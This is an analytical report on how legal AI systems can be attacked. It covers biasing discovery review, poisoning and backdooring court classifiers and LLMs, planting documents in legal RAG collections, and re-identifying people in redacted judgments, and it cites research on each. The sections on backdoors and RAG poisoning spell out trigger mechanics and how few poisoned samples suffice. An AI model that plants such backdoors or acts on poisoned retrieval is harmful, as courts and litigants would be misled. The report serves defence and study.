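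False claims do not always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-checking models. However, in *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), false claims tailored to the code misled four code-checking systems in more than 90% of cases. A suspect who has to write the claim before the seizure and gets only one attempt would probably see results closer to Thornton's, unless the suspect has practised on the same product. Neither result transfers neatly to private messages, because a model can check a claim about code against the code itself, but a phone may contain nothing that contradicts the story about the brother.

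### Searching your own files for your opponent

In civil cases, each side may have to give the other its relevant documents before trial, a process called disclosure, or discovery in the United States. The party that wrote the documents also searches them, so it can influence both the material and the classifier. Its lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry, but they have little reason to hope that it finds the most damaging email. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) calls this a "limited incentive to conduct the best possible search".

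Large cases involve too many documents for people to read, so lawyers use technology-assisted review (TAR), the method that the New York judge approved in Da Silva Moore. Lawyers label a first sample of documents, and a classifier trained on that sample ranks the rest. In one common version, continuous active learning, lawyers then read the highest-ranked documents and add their decisions to the training data, and the classifier ranks the remaining documents again. They stop when they are finding few relevant documents. Nobody reads most of the discard pile, the documents left at that point.

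To decide whether the search was good enough, lawyers estimate its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found. They read a random sample of the documents and check how many of the relevant ones the search had found. Recall matters more here than in a web search, where a few good results are enough. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) notes that many disclosure requests ask for "all" the evidence on a subject. But parties commonly accept an estimated recall of 70% to 80%, so a search can pass even though it misses a quarter of the relevant documents.

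The recall estimate is also imprecise when the sample contains few relevant documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. A conventional technology-assisted review (TAR) process had an estimated recall of 64.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52.3% to 75.3%. Its true recall could be anywhere from little more than half to a level many courts would accept.

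In Redgrave's test, generative AI had a recall of 87.7% and appeared to do better than the conventional process, in which junior lawyers made the final decisions and rejected many documents that the software had selected. Without those decisions, the conventional tool's recall was 97.2%, though it selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to reach this. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two approaches are comparable. They are not neutral, because they developed continuous active learning, which also did well in their analysis, but their point about the junior lawyers does not depend on which tool is better.

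The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers had accepted. When honest reviewers disagree this much, a party that deliberately mislabels a few hundred documents can easily explain the labels as a difference of opinion.

### Biasing the sample, the labels or the test

In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) examine how a party could weaken such a search while appearing to cooperate. Their example is a real dispute between the chip companies Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm denied taking part in a standards group, but at trial it emerged that the company had failed to hand over 21 emails from the group's mailing list. The original search did not use TAR, so they ask how a party could have used TAR to hide the same emails.

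One way to hide relevant emails is to bias the first sample. If Qualcomm's lawyers filled the irrelevant examples with messages from other mailing lists, the classifier could learn to treat mailing-list emails as irrelevant. It would then rank the 21 emails near the bottom, and the lawyers might stop before reaching them. Guha and colleagues ran a small simulation with two relevant documents among 1,329 irrelevant emails. Given one of the two as an example, the classifier needed about 400 rounds of labelling to find the other. They used a very simple model, so the result shows only that stopping early can miss relevant documents.

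Lawyers could also manipulate the labels by marking every slightly related technical document as relevant. The classifier would then find thousands of harmless documents, and its measured recall would be high even if it missed the important ones. A similar problem arises when one classifier handles two requests at once. If 100,000 documents match a broad request about patents and only 21 match a request about the standards group, those 21 make up about 0.02% of the relevant material, so training does little to teach the classifier to recognize them. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier simulation found high recall on every part of a combined request, but they think researchers need to test this on more kinds of data.

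A party can also bias the test without changing the search. Suppose a company has 800 relevant reports and 200 relevant emails. Its classifier works well on the formal language of reports but poorly on short emails full of abbreviations.

| | Reports | Emails | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Recall | 87.5% | 25% | 75% |

These figures come from Guha and colleagues, who use them to show that an acceptable total can hide a very poor result for one category. Overall recall is an average in which each category counts in proportion to its number of relevant documents:

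(0.8 × 87.5%) + (0.2 × 25%) = 75%

Suppose the company leaves emails out of the validation sample, perhaps because they are "difficult to process". The emails no longer count towards recall, so the reported figure rises from 75% to 87.5%, even though the search still misses 150 of the 200 relevant emails. If the two sides had agreed on a minimum of 80%, the search would now pass instead of failing. Every number in the report could be correct for the documents sampled, so the other side might not notice the problem unless it asked which documents the sample covered.

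A party can get the same effect by running keyword searches first and testing only the classifier. If the keywords keep 80% of the relevant documents and the classifier finds 80% of those, the classifier's recall is 80%, but the whole search finds only 64% of the relevant documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) therefore argues that recall must be measured over the entire collection, whatever combination of methods the lawyers used.

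A party can also raise its measured recall by adding an easy category of documents to the test. In Epic v. Apple, the plaintiffs complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of a single automatic email. They argued that if the test included these emails, Apple could report a recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. The agreed protocol already excluded large groups of duplicates or automatic messages from the calculation, but the two sides still argued about the issue before the court.

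### What the other side can check

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of technology-assisted review is possible but preventable. US courts can already punish lawyers who conceal evidence, including those who use a classifier to do it. Many attacks would also only partly succeed. Broadcom uncovered the missing emails by searching for keywords and questioning witnesses, and neither method depends on how Qualcomm's software ranked its documents.

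Court-approved protocols add checks. In a price-fixing case over broiler chickens, the court ordered random sampling of both the documents marked relevant and those marked irrelevant. Model agreements from the US Justice Department's antitrust division go further and let the department itself review documents the company's software rejected. These checks make the attacks on the test much harder. If the other side draws a sample from the whole discard pile, the company can't leave out the emails, and separate recall figures for reports and emails would reveal the 25%.

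Random sampling is much weaker against an attempt to hide a handful of documents. If the 21 emails are in a discard pile of one million documents and the other side reads 3,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 6%. Measuring recall by category helps only if somebody thinks of the right category and it contains enough relevant documents to measure. Sampling can reveal a search that is poor overall, but lawyers still need other clues about where to look to find a few crucial emails.

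The other side may not get to see the documents that the software discarded. US courts normally presume that a search was adequate until the opponent identifies a specific problem, which is difficult without seeing them. In Winfield v. City of New York, the plaintiffs alleged that an affordable housing programme discriminated against minority applicants, and they objected that the city had trained its software badly. The judge disagreed, but examined the process privately and ordered the city to give more details about the training. Smaller litigants may also lack the expertise to ask for the right figures, although they can copy a protocol from an earlier case. Guha and colleagues found too little data to say how often parties abuse technology-assisted review (TAR).

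Some forms of abuse may not break the rules. Combining two requests in one classifier or reporting only the overall recall can be a reasonable way to save money, so the opponent would struggle to prove bad faith. It is easier for the parties to prevent such abuse by agreeing on the method and the test before the search begins.

These checks can also expose private information about people outside the case. Most documents in a discard pile are irrelevant, and a sample from a company's email archive may include an employee's sick note or a customer's complaint, which the opponent's lawyers would then read. Handing over the trained classifier instead does not fully solve the problem, because someone may be able to extract private information from it. Guha and colleagues suggest an independent auditor who can examine the system and the documents but must keep the contents confidential. This would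 protect the employee better than giving the sample to the opponent, but someone would have to pay the auditor.

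## Poisoned training data and document collections

When a company mislabels documents in its own disclosure search, this poisoning weakens a classifier that its lawyers will use in one case. If somebody poisons a court's classifier in the same way, the errors can carry into every later case. Evasion happens once the model is in use, and each reworded document changes only its own label.

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so an ordinary test usually reveals it. A backdoor is harder to find because it has no effect until its trigger appears. Unlike a universal trigger, which exploits a weakness the model already has, a backdoor trigger works because the attacker trained the model to respond to it.

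### How a phrase becomes a rule

Suppose the court in the protection-order case retrains its urgency classifier every year on old requests and the labels clerks gave them. A law firm ends all its requests with the same polite closing, and a clerk colluding with the firm relabels some of its routine requests "urgent". Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) describe the same three steps in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*: choose examples with one label, add a fixed signature, and change the label.

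Training then adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

loss on honest examples + loss on poisoned examples

The model learns from the clean examples that assaults and threats are urgent. That rule fails on the poisoned examples, which are labelled urgent but describe nothing urgent. They all contain the closing formula, so the model can reduce its loss on them by treating the formula as strong evidence of urgency. This barely raises its loss on the clean examples, because very few of them contain the formula.

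A routine request might have a gap of −2 between its raw scores for "urgent" and "routine", which gives a score of 0.12. If the model has learned to add 4 to the gap when the formula appears, the gap becomes 2 and the score rises to 0.88, above the court's threshold of 0.8. Without the formula, the same request still scores 0.12, so a court that tests the model on requests from other firms will see normal accuracy.

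Researchers report two figures for a backdoored model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on all other inputs. In a worked example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the success rate is near 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

Attackers have moved from using specific words as backdoor triggers to using writing styles and sentence structures, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trigger can also be a topic. Topic triggers could be the most harmful kind in a court, because a backdoor that reacts to claims against one company would work without anyone adding anything to later filings.

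### From 1% of the data to 250 documents

Chan and colleagues poisoned classifiers of business reviews, using themes as triggers. They generated positive reviews that mentioned Asian food or a waitress and labelled them negative. They also poisoned models that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a BERT classifier chose the wrong label in more than 80% of triggered cases, while its accuracy on clean text stayed close to normal. On the reviews, the effect faded when the poisoned share fell to about 0.2% for one theme and 0.05% for the other.

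Some of the paper's success rates overstate the effect of the poisoning. On one set of sentence pairs, a BERT model trained on clean data already gave the attacker's label, "contradiction", to 54.5% of the triggered texts, probably because adding the trigger had changed their meaning. In the opposite direction, the clean model gave the attacker's label in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and poisoning 5% of the training data raised this to 98.7%, so the backdoor was real. The poisoned text was also often clumsy, and human raters found only 29% of the reviews with the Asian theme natural, compared with 96% of the originals.

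The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Its results gave the danger as a percentage, which suggests that a bigger training set is safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 LLMs from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

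They tested a simple behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after the trigger. This took 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Anthropic describes the behaviour as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful ones. A court would notice gibberish at once but might miss a wrong label, which looks like any other.

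Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests are closer to what a court might do, since fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. They also fitted a formula to the results, where n is the number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

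success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^b)

By this formula, an attacker facing 200,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about six more poisoned ones for the same success rate. The formula is better for estimating the trend than exact counts, because it predicts an 80% success rate with fewer than 40 poisoned examples, and more were needed in the tests.

*Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) suggests that a small fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor, but that the number varies with the training settings. Its backdoor made the model Qwen3-8B answer "Michael" in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough, but 400 were not. That minimum seems to depend on the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment), which was 128. Extra clean data weakened the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500,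 the highest success rate in each run was between 42% and 62%, even among 400,000 clean examples.

### A court that retrains on 200,000 filings

The table applies these results to a court with 200,000 filings in its training set.

| Basis for the estimate | Poisoned filings needed | Share of 200,000 | If the training set doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 1% (Chan and colleagues) | 2,000 | 1% | 4,000 |
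| Fixed number, lower estimate (Souly and colleagues) | 50–90 | 0.025–0.045% | 50–90 |
| Fixed number, higher estimate (*Homeopathic Learning*) | 1,500 | 0.75% | 1,500 |

If the filings cover two years, 90 poisoned ones are fewer than one a week, which a single busy lawyer could manage. To reach 2,000, an attacker would have to file about 19 a week, which is realistic only for a large firm or a company that litigates constantly, such as a bank. Collecting more data can protect the court if the attack depends on the share of filings that are poisoned. If it depends on the number, more data gives little protection and creates more opportunities for an attacker.

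None of these figures comes from a court. Souly and colleagues and *Homeopathic Learning* fine-tuned LLMs, while the urgency classifier is a small BERT-type model. In all three studies, the attacker chose both the text and the correct answer for each poisoned example, and few people have that much control over a court's data.

### Who could supply the poison

A litigant or lawyer controls the text of a filing but not its label. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks, which use wrong labels, from "clean-label" attacks, which leave the labels correct. A firm could try a clean-label attack by putting its closing formula only into requests that really are urgent. The clerks would label them correctly, but the model might still learn to associate the formula with urgency. The firm could then add the formula to routine requests.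 This attack should be harder than the clerk's method, because the assaults described in the urgent requests already explain the label, so learning the formula improves the model's predictions less.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes "natural" trojans, which arise from chance patterns in training data and are hard to isolate. If one legal aid office handles most of a city's domestic violence cases, a classifier may learn to treat its letterhead as a sign of urgency.

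Clerks control the labels, so a dishonest clerk can poison the training data without writing any text. The court's own classifier can also poison it accidentally, when its mistakes are reused as labels. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models this process in malware detection, where a program fools one classifier and its wrong label enters the training data of the next. In a court, a reworded request that wrongly reached the urgent queue would become an example of an urgent request in next year's training data, unless a clerk corrected the label. With the correct label, the same request would be useful for the kind of adversarial training that Raj and Devi tested.

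Courts also download models. In *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, Omar (2023) warns that attackers can publish a backdoored model on a public repository such as Hugging Face, and that the backdoor can survive when the user retrains the model. The evidence on survival is mixed. Souly and colleagues cut their German backdoor's success rate to below 30% with about 100 corrective examples, but they knew what behaviour to correct. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), when poisoned data made up 0.1% of the original training data, the backdoor still had a success rate of about 20% after all later training. At 0.01% or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. That result is little reassurance about a model from an unknown publisher, who can use as much poisoned data as they like.

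No published experiment appears to have poisoned a model trained on court filings. The closest work on training data may be *BadJudge* (2025), which poisoned LLMs that rate other models' answers. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time. In another set of tests, a rare-word trigger raised the success rate from 22.5% to 95%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. An owner would probably notice that drop, although backdoors are usually described as invisible. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses legal material, but it gives LLMs subtly altered EU legal texts along with a question and doesn't alter their training.

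### Planted documents in a search collection

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts a question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, picks the few documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's, and gives them to an LLM, which uses them to write an answer. *TRIS* (2026) points out that an attacker who can add a document to the collection doesn't need to affect any training.

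One part of a planted document has to resemble the expected question closely enough for the software to select the document, and another part has to lead the LLM to the wrong answer. If the former partner's lawyer expects judges to ask when a parent accused of assault may see a child, a planted memorandum could repeat that question and misstate the rule. The software would select the memorandum whenever a judge asked something similar, in any court case, until somebody removed it.

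*PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) needed only one document per question. With 100 such documents planted, the software selected none of them when asked 100 unrelated questions, so ordinary users would see nothing wrong.

These experiments mostly use general-knowledge questions, and a specialist collection may be harder to poison. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested generic documents planted among 156,777 technical documents from a network security company, and the software never selected them. Documents written for that collection, using the model that converted its texts into numbers, ranked first or second in all three scenarios tested. Court language is just as distinctive, but much of it is public, so a lawyer could imitate it easily.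 The lawyer would still have to find out, or guess, which model the court uses to convert its texts.

Attackers may find it easier to get a document into the collection in law than in other fields. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that in litigation "the adversary writes part of the agent's input by design". If a court's tool searches old filings as well as judgments, any litigant can add to its collection by filing a document.

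### No documented case in a justice system

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning the training data or search collection of a court, prosecutor or police force. The known court incidents, including those reported in SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) and Daily Jus (2026), were prompt injections.

An invented case has entered a legal database by accident. In Mata v. Avianca, a US case involving precedents that a chatbot had invented, Judge Castel attached one of them, "Varghese", to his opinion as a warning, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) shows that the legal database Lexis nevertheless displayed the invented case. A person can read the watermark, but software that extracts only the body text might drop it.

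In an example from outside legal work, Stoner (2026), in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, describes planting a false championship on Wikipedia, where it had survived since early 2025. Stoner argues that reverting the edit would not help with models that had already trained on the page. The example shows that false text can stay in a trusted source, but not that every model trained since then has learned it.

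### Records, tests and limits on retraining

The most useful defence is probably a provenance record that shows, for each training example, who wrote the document, who labelled it, when it entered the dataset and whether anyone has changed it since. If the court discovers the dishonest clerk, it can find and remove every label that clerk assigned, then retrain the classifier. But the record can't show that a label was assigned honestly. The clerk had permission to assign labels, and the firm's requests were genuine filings.

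A court can detect crude poisoning with a trusted test set that it keeps away from the people who label training data. The test will miss a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the set. The court could improve the test by finding phrases that are common in one filer's documents, adding them to other requests and checking whether the labels change. This would expose the closing formula but not a trigger based on style or topic. For LLM classifiers, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes asking for a short reason with each label and checking whether the document supports it. A small BERT-type model gives no reasons, but its owner can inspect its weights for traces of a trigger, which a court that rents a commercial LLM normally can't do.

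Filters look for suspicious documents before the model uses them. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the tendency of planted texts to share unusually many words with both the question and the attacker's answer. Legitimate legal summaries often do the same, so a court could expect false alarms. Human review is also unreliable. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten reviewers with experience in language research flagged only 14.7% of the fluent planted documents, compared with 56.7% of the clumsier ones from *PoisonedRAG*.

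The closest test on law-like text is in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026). The paper reports defence results for only one of its two attacks and does not test an attacker who keeps adapting to the defence, so it is weak evidence that a filter would stop a determined litigant.

Limits on retraining reduce what any one person can contribute. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Omar cites, was repeating users' abuse less than 24 hours after its launch in 2016. A court's classifier doesn't need to learn that fast. The court can retrain it once a year, use only labels that a second person has checked, and compare the new model's labels with the old one's before switching. It can also cap the number of filings from each firm in the training data. With a cap of 40, one firm could not reach even the lowest estimate in the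 table, but a bank that uses several firms could. The cap would also exclude many of the legal aid office's genuine requests, which may be the court's best examples of urgency.

A search collection is easier to repair than a trained model, because the court can delete a planted document without retraining the model. But to find the cases the document has already affected, the court needs a log of which documents the tool used for each answer.

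## How personal data gets out: wrong labels, failed redaction and re-identification

If a litigant fools a classifier that decides who may read a document, the harm may be permanent, because nobody can make a reader forget an address. This differs from fooling an urgency classifier, where the court can still hear the delayed case later. Personal data can also escape when a court publishes a judgment with a name left in, when a reader works out who "Ms B." is, or when a model's output reveals something from the files it has processed. Many of these leaks start as ordinary errors, so an attacker only has to find them.

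### Labels that decide who may read a document

A confidentiality label that is too low exposes a document to people who should not see it, and one that is too high keeps it from people who need it. Researchers have tested attacks on such labels using declassified NATO documents. The defences make classification less accurate, which in a court would mean more wrong labels on filings that nobody has manipulated.

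In the protection-order case, the former partner can't edit the page with the woman's address, so he could only hope that the classifier labels it "parties only". He has more influence over the documents he files himself. In his reply, he could describe what he remembers of her therapist's writing about her, using the bland wording of a scheduling letter. If the classifier then labels the reply "public", her neighbours can read about her treatment.

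He could also try to raise a label. If he used rewording or prompt injection to get an accusation against her marked "withheld from the other party", the judge would read it and she would have no chance to answer. A court can correct a label that is too high more easily than one that is too low, but only if somebody complains, and a person who can't see a document may not know it exists.

A court that tries to prevent leaks makes this second attack easier. Suppose a classifier gives a reliable probability, p, that a page is sensitive. Let L be the harm from leaking a sensitive page and W the harm from withholding a harmless one. Releasing the page has an expected harm of p × L, and withholding it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W. The court should therefore release the page only if

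p < W ÷ (L + W)

If a leak is 50 times as harmful as a wrongly withheld page, a page should be withheld when its score passes 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. That limit is sensible for an address, but it lets a litigant keep a harmless document from the other side by raising its score from just 1% to 3%. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring a person to approve each "withheld from the other party" label, since few documents should need it.

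### Redaction as thousands of small decisions

In *GiusBERTo*, Salierno, Bertè and colleagues (2024) describe a BERT-type model they built to redact pension decisions of the Italian Court of Auditors. It gives each token one of three labels: the beginning of something to remove, the continuation of it, or neither. In the invented phrase "Anna Verdi, represented by Luca Neri", the model should label "Anna" as a beginning, "Verdi" as a continuation, and the rest as neither, because the court publishes lawyers' names. The model labels about 1,400 tokens in an average decision.

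The researchers labelled the training data automatically by comparing original decisions with the versions the court had already redacted. Software marked a word as removed if it could not find the word near the same place in the redacted version. This produced 122,237 labelled decisions, but the labels repeated the court's past mistakes, so the model was trained to leave in any names that clerks had overlooked.

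GiusBERTo has a reported accuracy of 97.12%, but about 99.2% of the tokens in the labelled decisions need no redaction, so a program that removed nothing would be more accurate. The model's recall of 92.46% and precision of 85% are more useful but also need some caution, because with so few tokens to remove, they would normally correspond to an accuracy of about 99.8%. The researchers probably did not calculate all three figures in the same way.

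*LegNER* (Karamitsos, Roufas and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with EU judgments in English. Its model recognises people, organisations, places, dates, laws and case numbers. On 232 test judgments, it had a recall of 99.3% overall and 99.1% for people's names. The overall figure seems slightly too high, because the recalls for the six types average only about 98.5% when weighted by how often each type occurs in the dataset. The model also marks every person, including judges, so a court that publishes judges' names would need to restore them afterwards.

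Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses software to suggest redactions to its staff, who make the final decision. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) mentions that an earlier project raised the software's recall from 83% to 93%. The table shows what each recall would mean for 100,000 names, assuming recall is the same for names as for all redacted items.

| System | Reported recall | Names missed per 100,000 |
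|---|---|---|
| Swiss court's software, before the improvement | 83% | 17,000 |
| Swiss court's software, after the improvement | 93% | 7,000 |
| GiusBERTo | 92.46% | 7,540 |
| LegNER | 99.1% | 900 |

Even LegNER's miss rate adds up within a single document. The judgments in its dataset mention people about 47 times each. If the software had an independent 0.9% chance of missing each mention, about 35% of judgments would contain at least one missed name (1 − 0.991^47). In practice the misses probably cluster, because software that misses an unusual surname once is likely to miss it again. Fewer judgments would then contain a missed name, but most of the risk would fall on people with unusual surnames, who are also the easiest to look up.

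Neither paper reports a test with deliberate misspellings or any other manipulation. This gap is important because judgments quote what the parties write. The former partner could misspell the woman's surname by one letter throughout his reply, and anyone who knew her would still recognise it. If the judge quoted the reply and the software did not label the misspelled surname as a name, it would appear in the published decision. The attack might well fail, since words such as "Ms" before the surname also help a model to identify a name. A court could test this with little effort by altering names in old judgments and measuring recall again.

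### What a missed or crude redaction gives away

A single missed mention of a name can reveal the mentions that were masked. In *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, Ochs and Habernal (2026) masked personal data in Czech court notices with Presidio, a popular open-source tool. One notice contained the same sentence three times, naming the person who certified a true copy. Presidio missed the name once, and an LLM used it to fill in the other two gaps. A human reader could have done the same. Recall per mention therefore understates the risk to a person whose name appears many times.

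Some redaction methods reveal information even when they are applied to every identifying detail. A black rectangle drawn over text in a PDF can leave the characters underneath, where anyone can copy them and software can extract them, as it can with white text. Replacing each letter of a name with a dot shows how long the name is. Keeping the person's real initials narrows the candidates far more, especially in a small town or profession.

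Other details stay in because the software isn't set up to look for them. None of LegNER's six types covers a diagnosis, an occupation or a family relationship. If the court published the decision in the protection-order case with every name, place and date removed, it might still describe a nurse who broke her wrist, moved to another town and enrolled her son in a school for deaf children. No single detail identifies her, but very few people fit all of them.

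Removing all such details would protect her better, but courts have to explain why somebody won. If a medical malpractice ruling depends on whether the doctor was a specialist, a court that removes the doctor's field also removes the reasoning. How much detail a court can safely leave in depends on what a determined reader can work out from it.

### Law students and 50 German decisions

Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, tested this with 54 law students. From about 356,000 published decisions, the researchers chose 50 civil and criminal ones that used a wide range of redaction methods. Each student worked alone with a web browser and had up to 35 minutes per decision. The students had little or no experience of re-identification, no advice on how to do it, and no money for paid sources.

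The decisions contained 484 hidden items, including names, places, dates and web addresses. The students were fairly confident they had worked out 184 of them, and the researchers confirmed 120, or 25% of the total. The researchers checked the answers against public sources because they had no access to the original decisions, so some of the 64 unconfirmed answers may have been right.

These 120 items include cities as well as names of individuals, so they do not represent 120 people. Several students worked on each item. If each student's chance at each item is counted separately, names of individuals made up 37% of the chances but only 24% of the confirmed successes, while cities made up 12% of the chances and 20% of the successes. Real initials were the least effective redaction method, with 23% of the chances and 45% of the successes. Some German courts have nevertheless dismissed complaints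 about poor redaction because they considered initials enough.

The students mostly used details that the courts had left in. For example, anyone can identify an unnamed athlete who came fifth in a named tournament by looking up the results. News sites were the most common source, followed by the websites of the people and companies involved. Related court decisions also helped, because a lower court sometimes left in details that a higher court had removed.

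An average attempt cost about €7 and took the student 33 minutes, only 16 of them on public sources. These figures matter because European law treats information as anonymous only if identifying the person would take an unreasonable effort. Deuber and colleagues argue convincingly that an effort this small must count as reasonable. The 25% is not an estimate for German decisions in general, because the researchers chose the 50 decisions for their variety of redactions, and some involved prominent people or had attracted press coverage.

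### From one Swiss ruling to web-searching models

In the same year, Nyffenegger and colleagues tested whether LLMs could do this on a large scale. They gave several models 7,673 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2019 and asked for the name of the person behind the redaction. The court checked the plausible guesses, since only it knew the answers. The models identified only one person, and the ones that succeeded were small models trained on Swiss legal text. The researchers gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most reasonable guesses. It replied each time that the text did not contain the person's name.

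In a second test, Nyffenegger and colleagues gave the models outside information. They found seven rulings that they could link to a named person by hand, and collected about 2,000 news articles, half of them unrelated. Software selected the five passages that best matched a summary of each ruling and gave them to GPT-4, which identified five of the seven people. That count includes partial names, and GPT-4 gave the full name only once. The researchers concluded that the risk from LLMs was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now", and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cited that finding two years later.

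In a March 2026 paper, Ochs and Habernal argue that such research overstates what the attacks achieve. In the Swiss test, newspapers had already published the names. Another experiment tested whether GPT-3 could recognise celebrities from rewritten Wikipedia biographies, but the model had almost certainly been trained on the originals. In others, the model had already been trained on the unredacted court cases. A high score in such a test may reflect memorised answers rather than weak redaction.

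To avoid this, they looked for documents that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. They used 28 Czech court notices from 2018. The courts had linked to the notices for at most 30 days but never deleted them. They translated the notices into English, masked the personal data and gave each one to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with three guesses allowed for each gap. The model recovered 5.5% of the hidden items exactly. It recovered 11.9% of the places but only 0.8% of people's names (two of 243), and both names seem to come from the sentence that Presidio had missed. Where the text contained no clue, the model guessed common Czech names such as Jan Novák.

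Ochs and Habernal are right that the Swiss test cannot show a flaw in the redaction tool, because no tool can remove a name from a newspaper. Their argument is less convincing from the point of view of the person in the ruling. A newspaper may name a defendant and report the sentence, while the ruling describes the defendant's illness or abusive childhood without naming them. Once somebody links the two, readers learn these details about a named person. Re-identification has already harmed people. Over about a decade, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names after others had re-identified them as convicts. Nyffenegger and colleagues attribute these re-identifications to careless press coverage and do not mention AI as a cause.

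*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) tested much stronger models and let them search the web. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person, and removed all names and other direct identifiers. They then asked 15 set-ups of various models to identify the speaker using up to ten searches. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used models with downloadable weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run without a company's supervision.

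Three of the models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without any search, from what they had learned in training. When a search result contained the right person, the models identified them more than 88% of the time. Software that masked names, places and organisations did not help much. In a sample of interviews where the models could identify the speaker, at least one model could still do so in 85.3% of them after the masking. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and halved average accuracy, but a court can't publish false facts in a judgment.

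### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Who searched, and with what | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuber and colleagues | Law students with web access | 50 German decisions | 25% of hidden items confirmed |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | LLMs without outside information | 7,673 Swiss rulings | 1 person identified |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | GPT-4 with selected news articles | 7 Swiss rulings | 5 people identified, mostly by part of a name |
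| Ochs and Habernal | gpt-oss-120b without web access | 28 Czech court notices | 5.5% of hidden items, 0.8% of names |
| Wen and Li | 2026 models with web search | 822 artificial interviews | 47–48% of people for the best five set-ups |

Outside information explains much of the difference. Models working from memory could almost never identify people in the Swiss rulings, but GPT-4 could identify most people in the second test once it had the right articles. The Czech notices were short forms about undelivered letters, with nothing to look up once the names and addresses were removed. The artificial interviews were full of details about people's careers, which the model could search for.

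The people Wen and Li chose were also easier to find than most, because they had invited questions from strangers on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in anonymised form, they found only 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. The true share may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the real names, but the gap suggests that 48% would be far too high for ordinary people, such as witnesses with no public profile.

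An LLM wrote the artificial interviews from public web pages that the tested models may have been trained on, so the 15% to 28% that models identified without searching may partly reflect memorised text. Ochs and Habernal had warned about this weakness. It matters less for the results with web search, since a real attacker could also use whatever the model has memorised.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. The researchers raise the possibility that GPT-4 said the text did not contain the person's name because of OpenAI's caution. In Wen and Li's test, an instruction to protect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the model had already retrieved the name in 37% of the answers that withheld it. If a court tests its redaction with a commercial chatbot and the chatbot refuses to answer, the court still doesn't know what a less cautious model would find.

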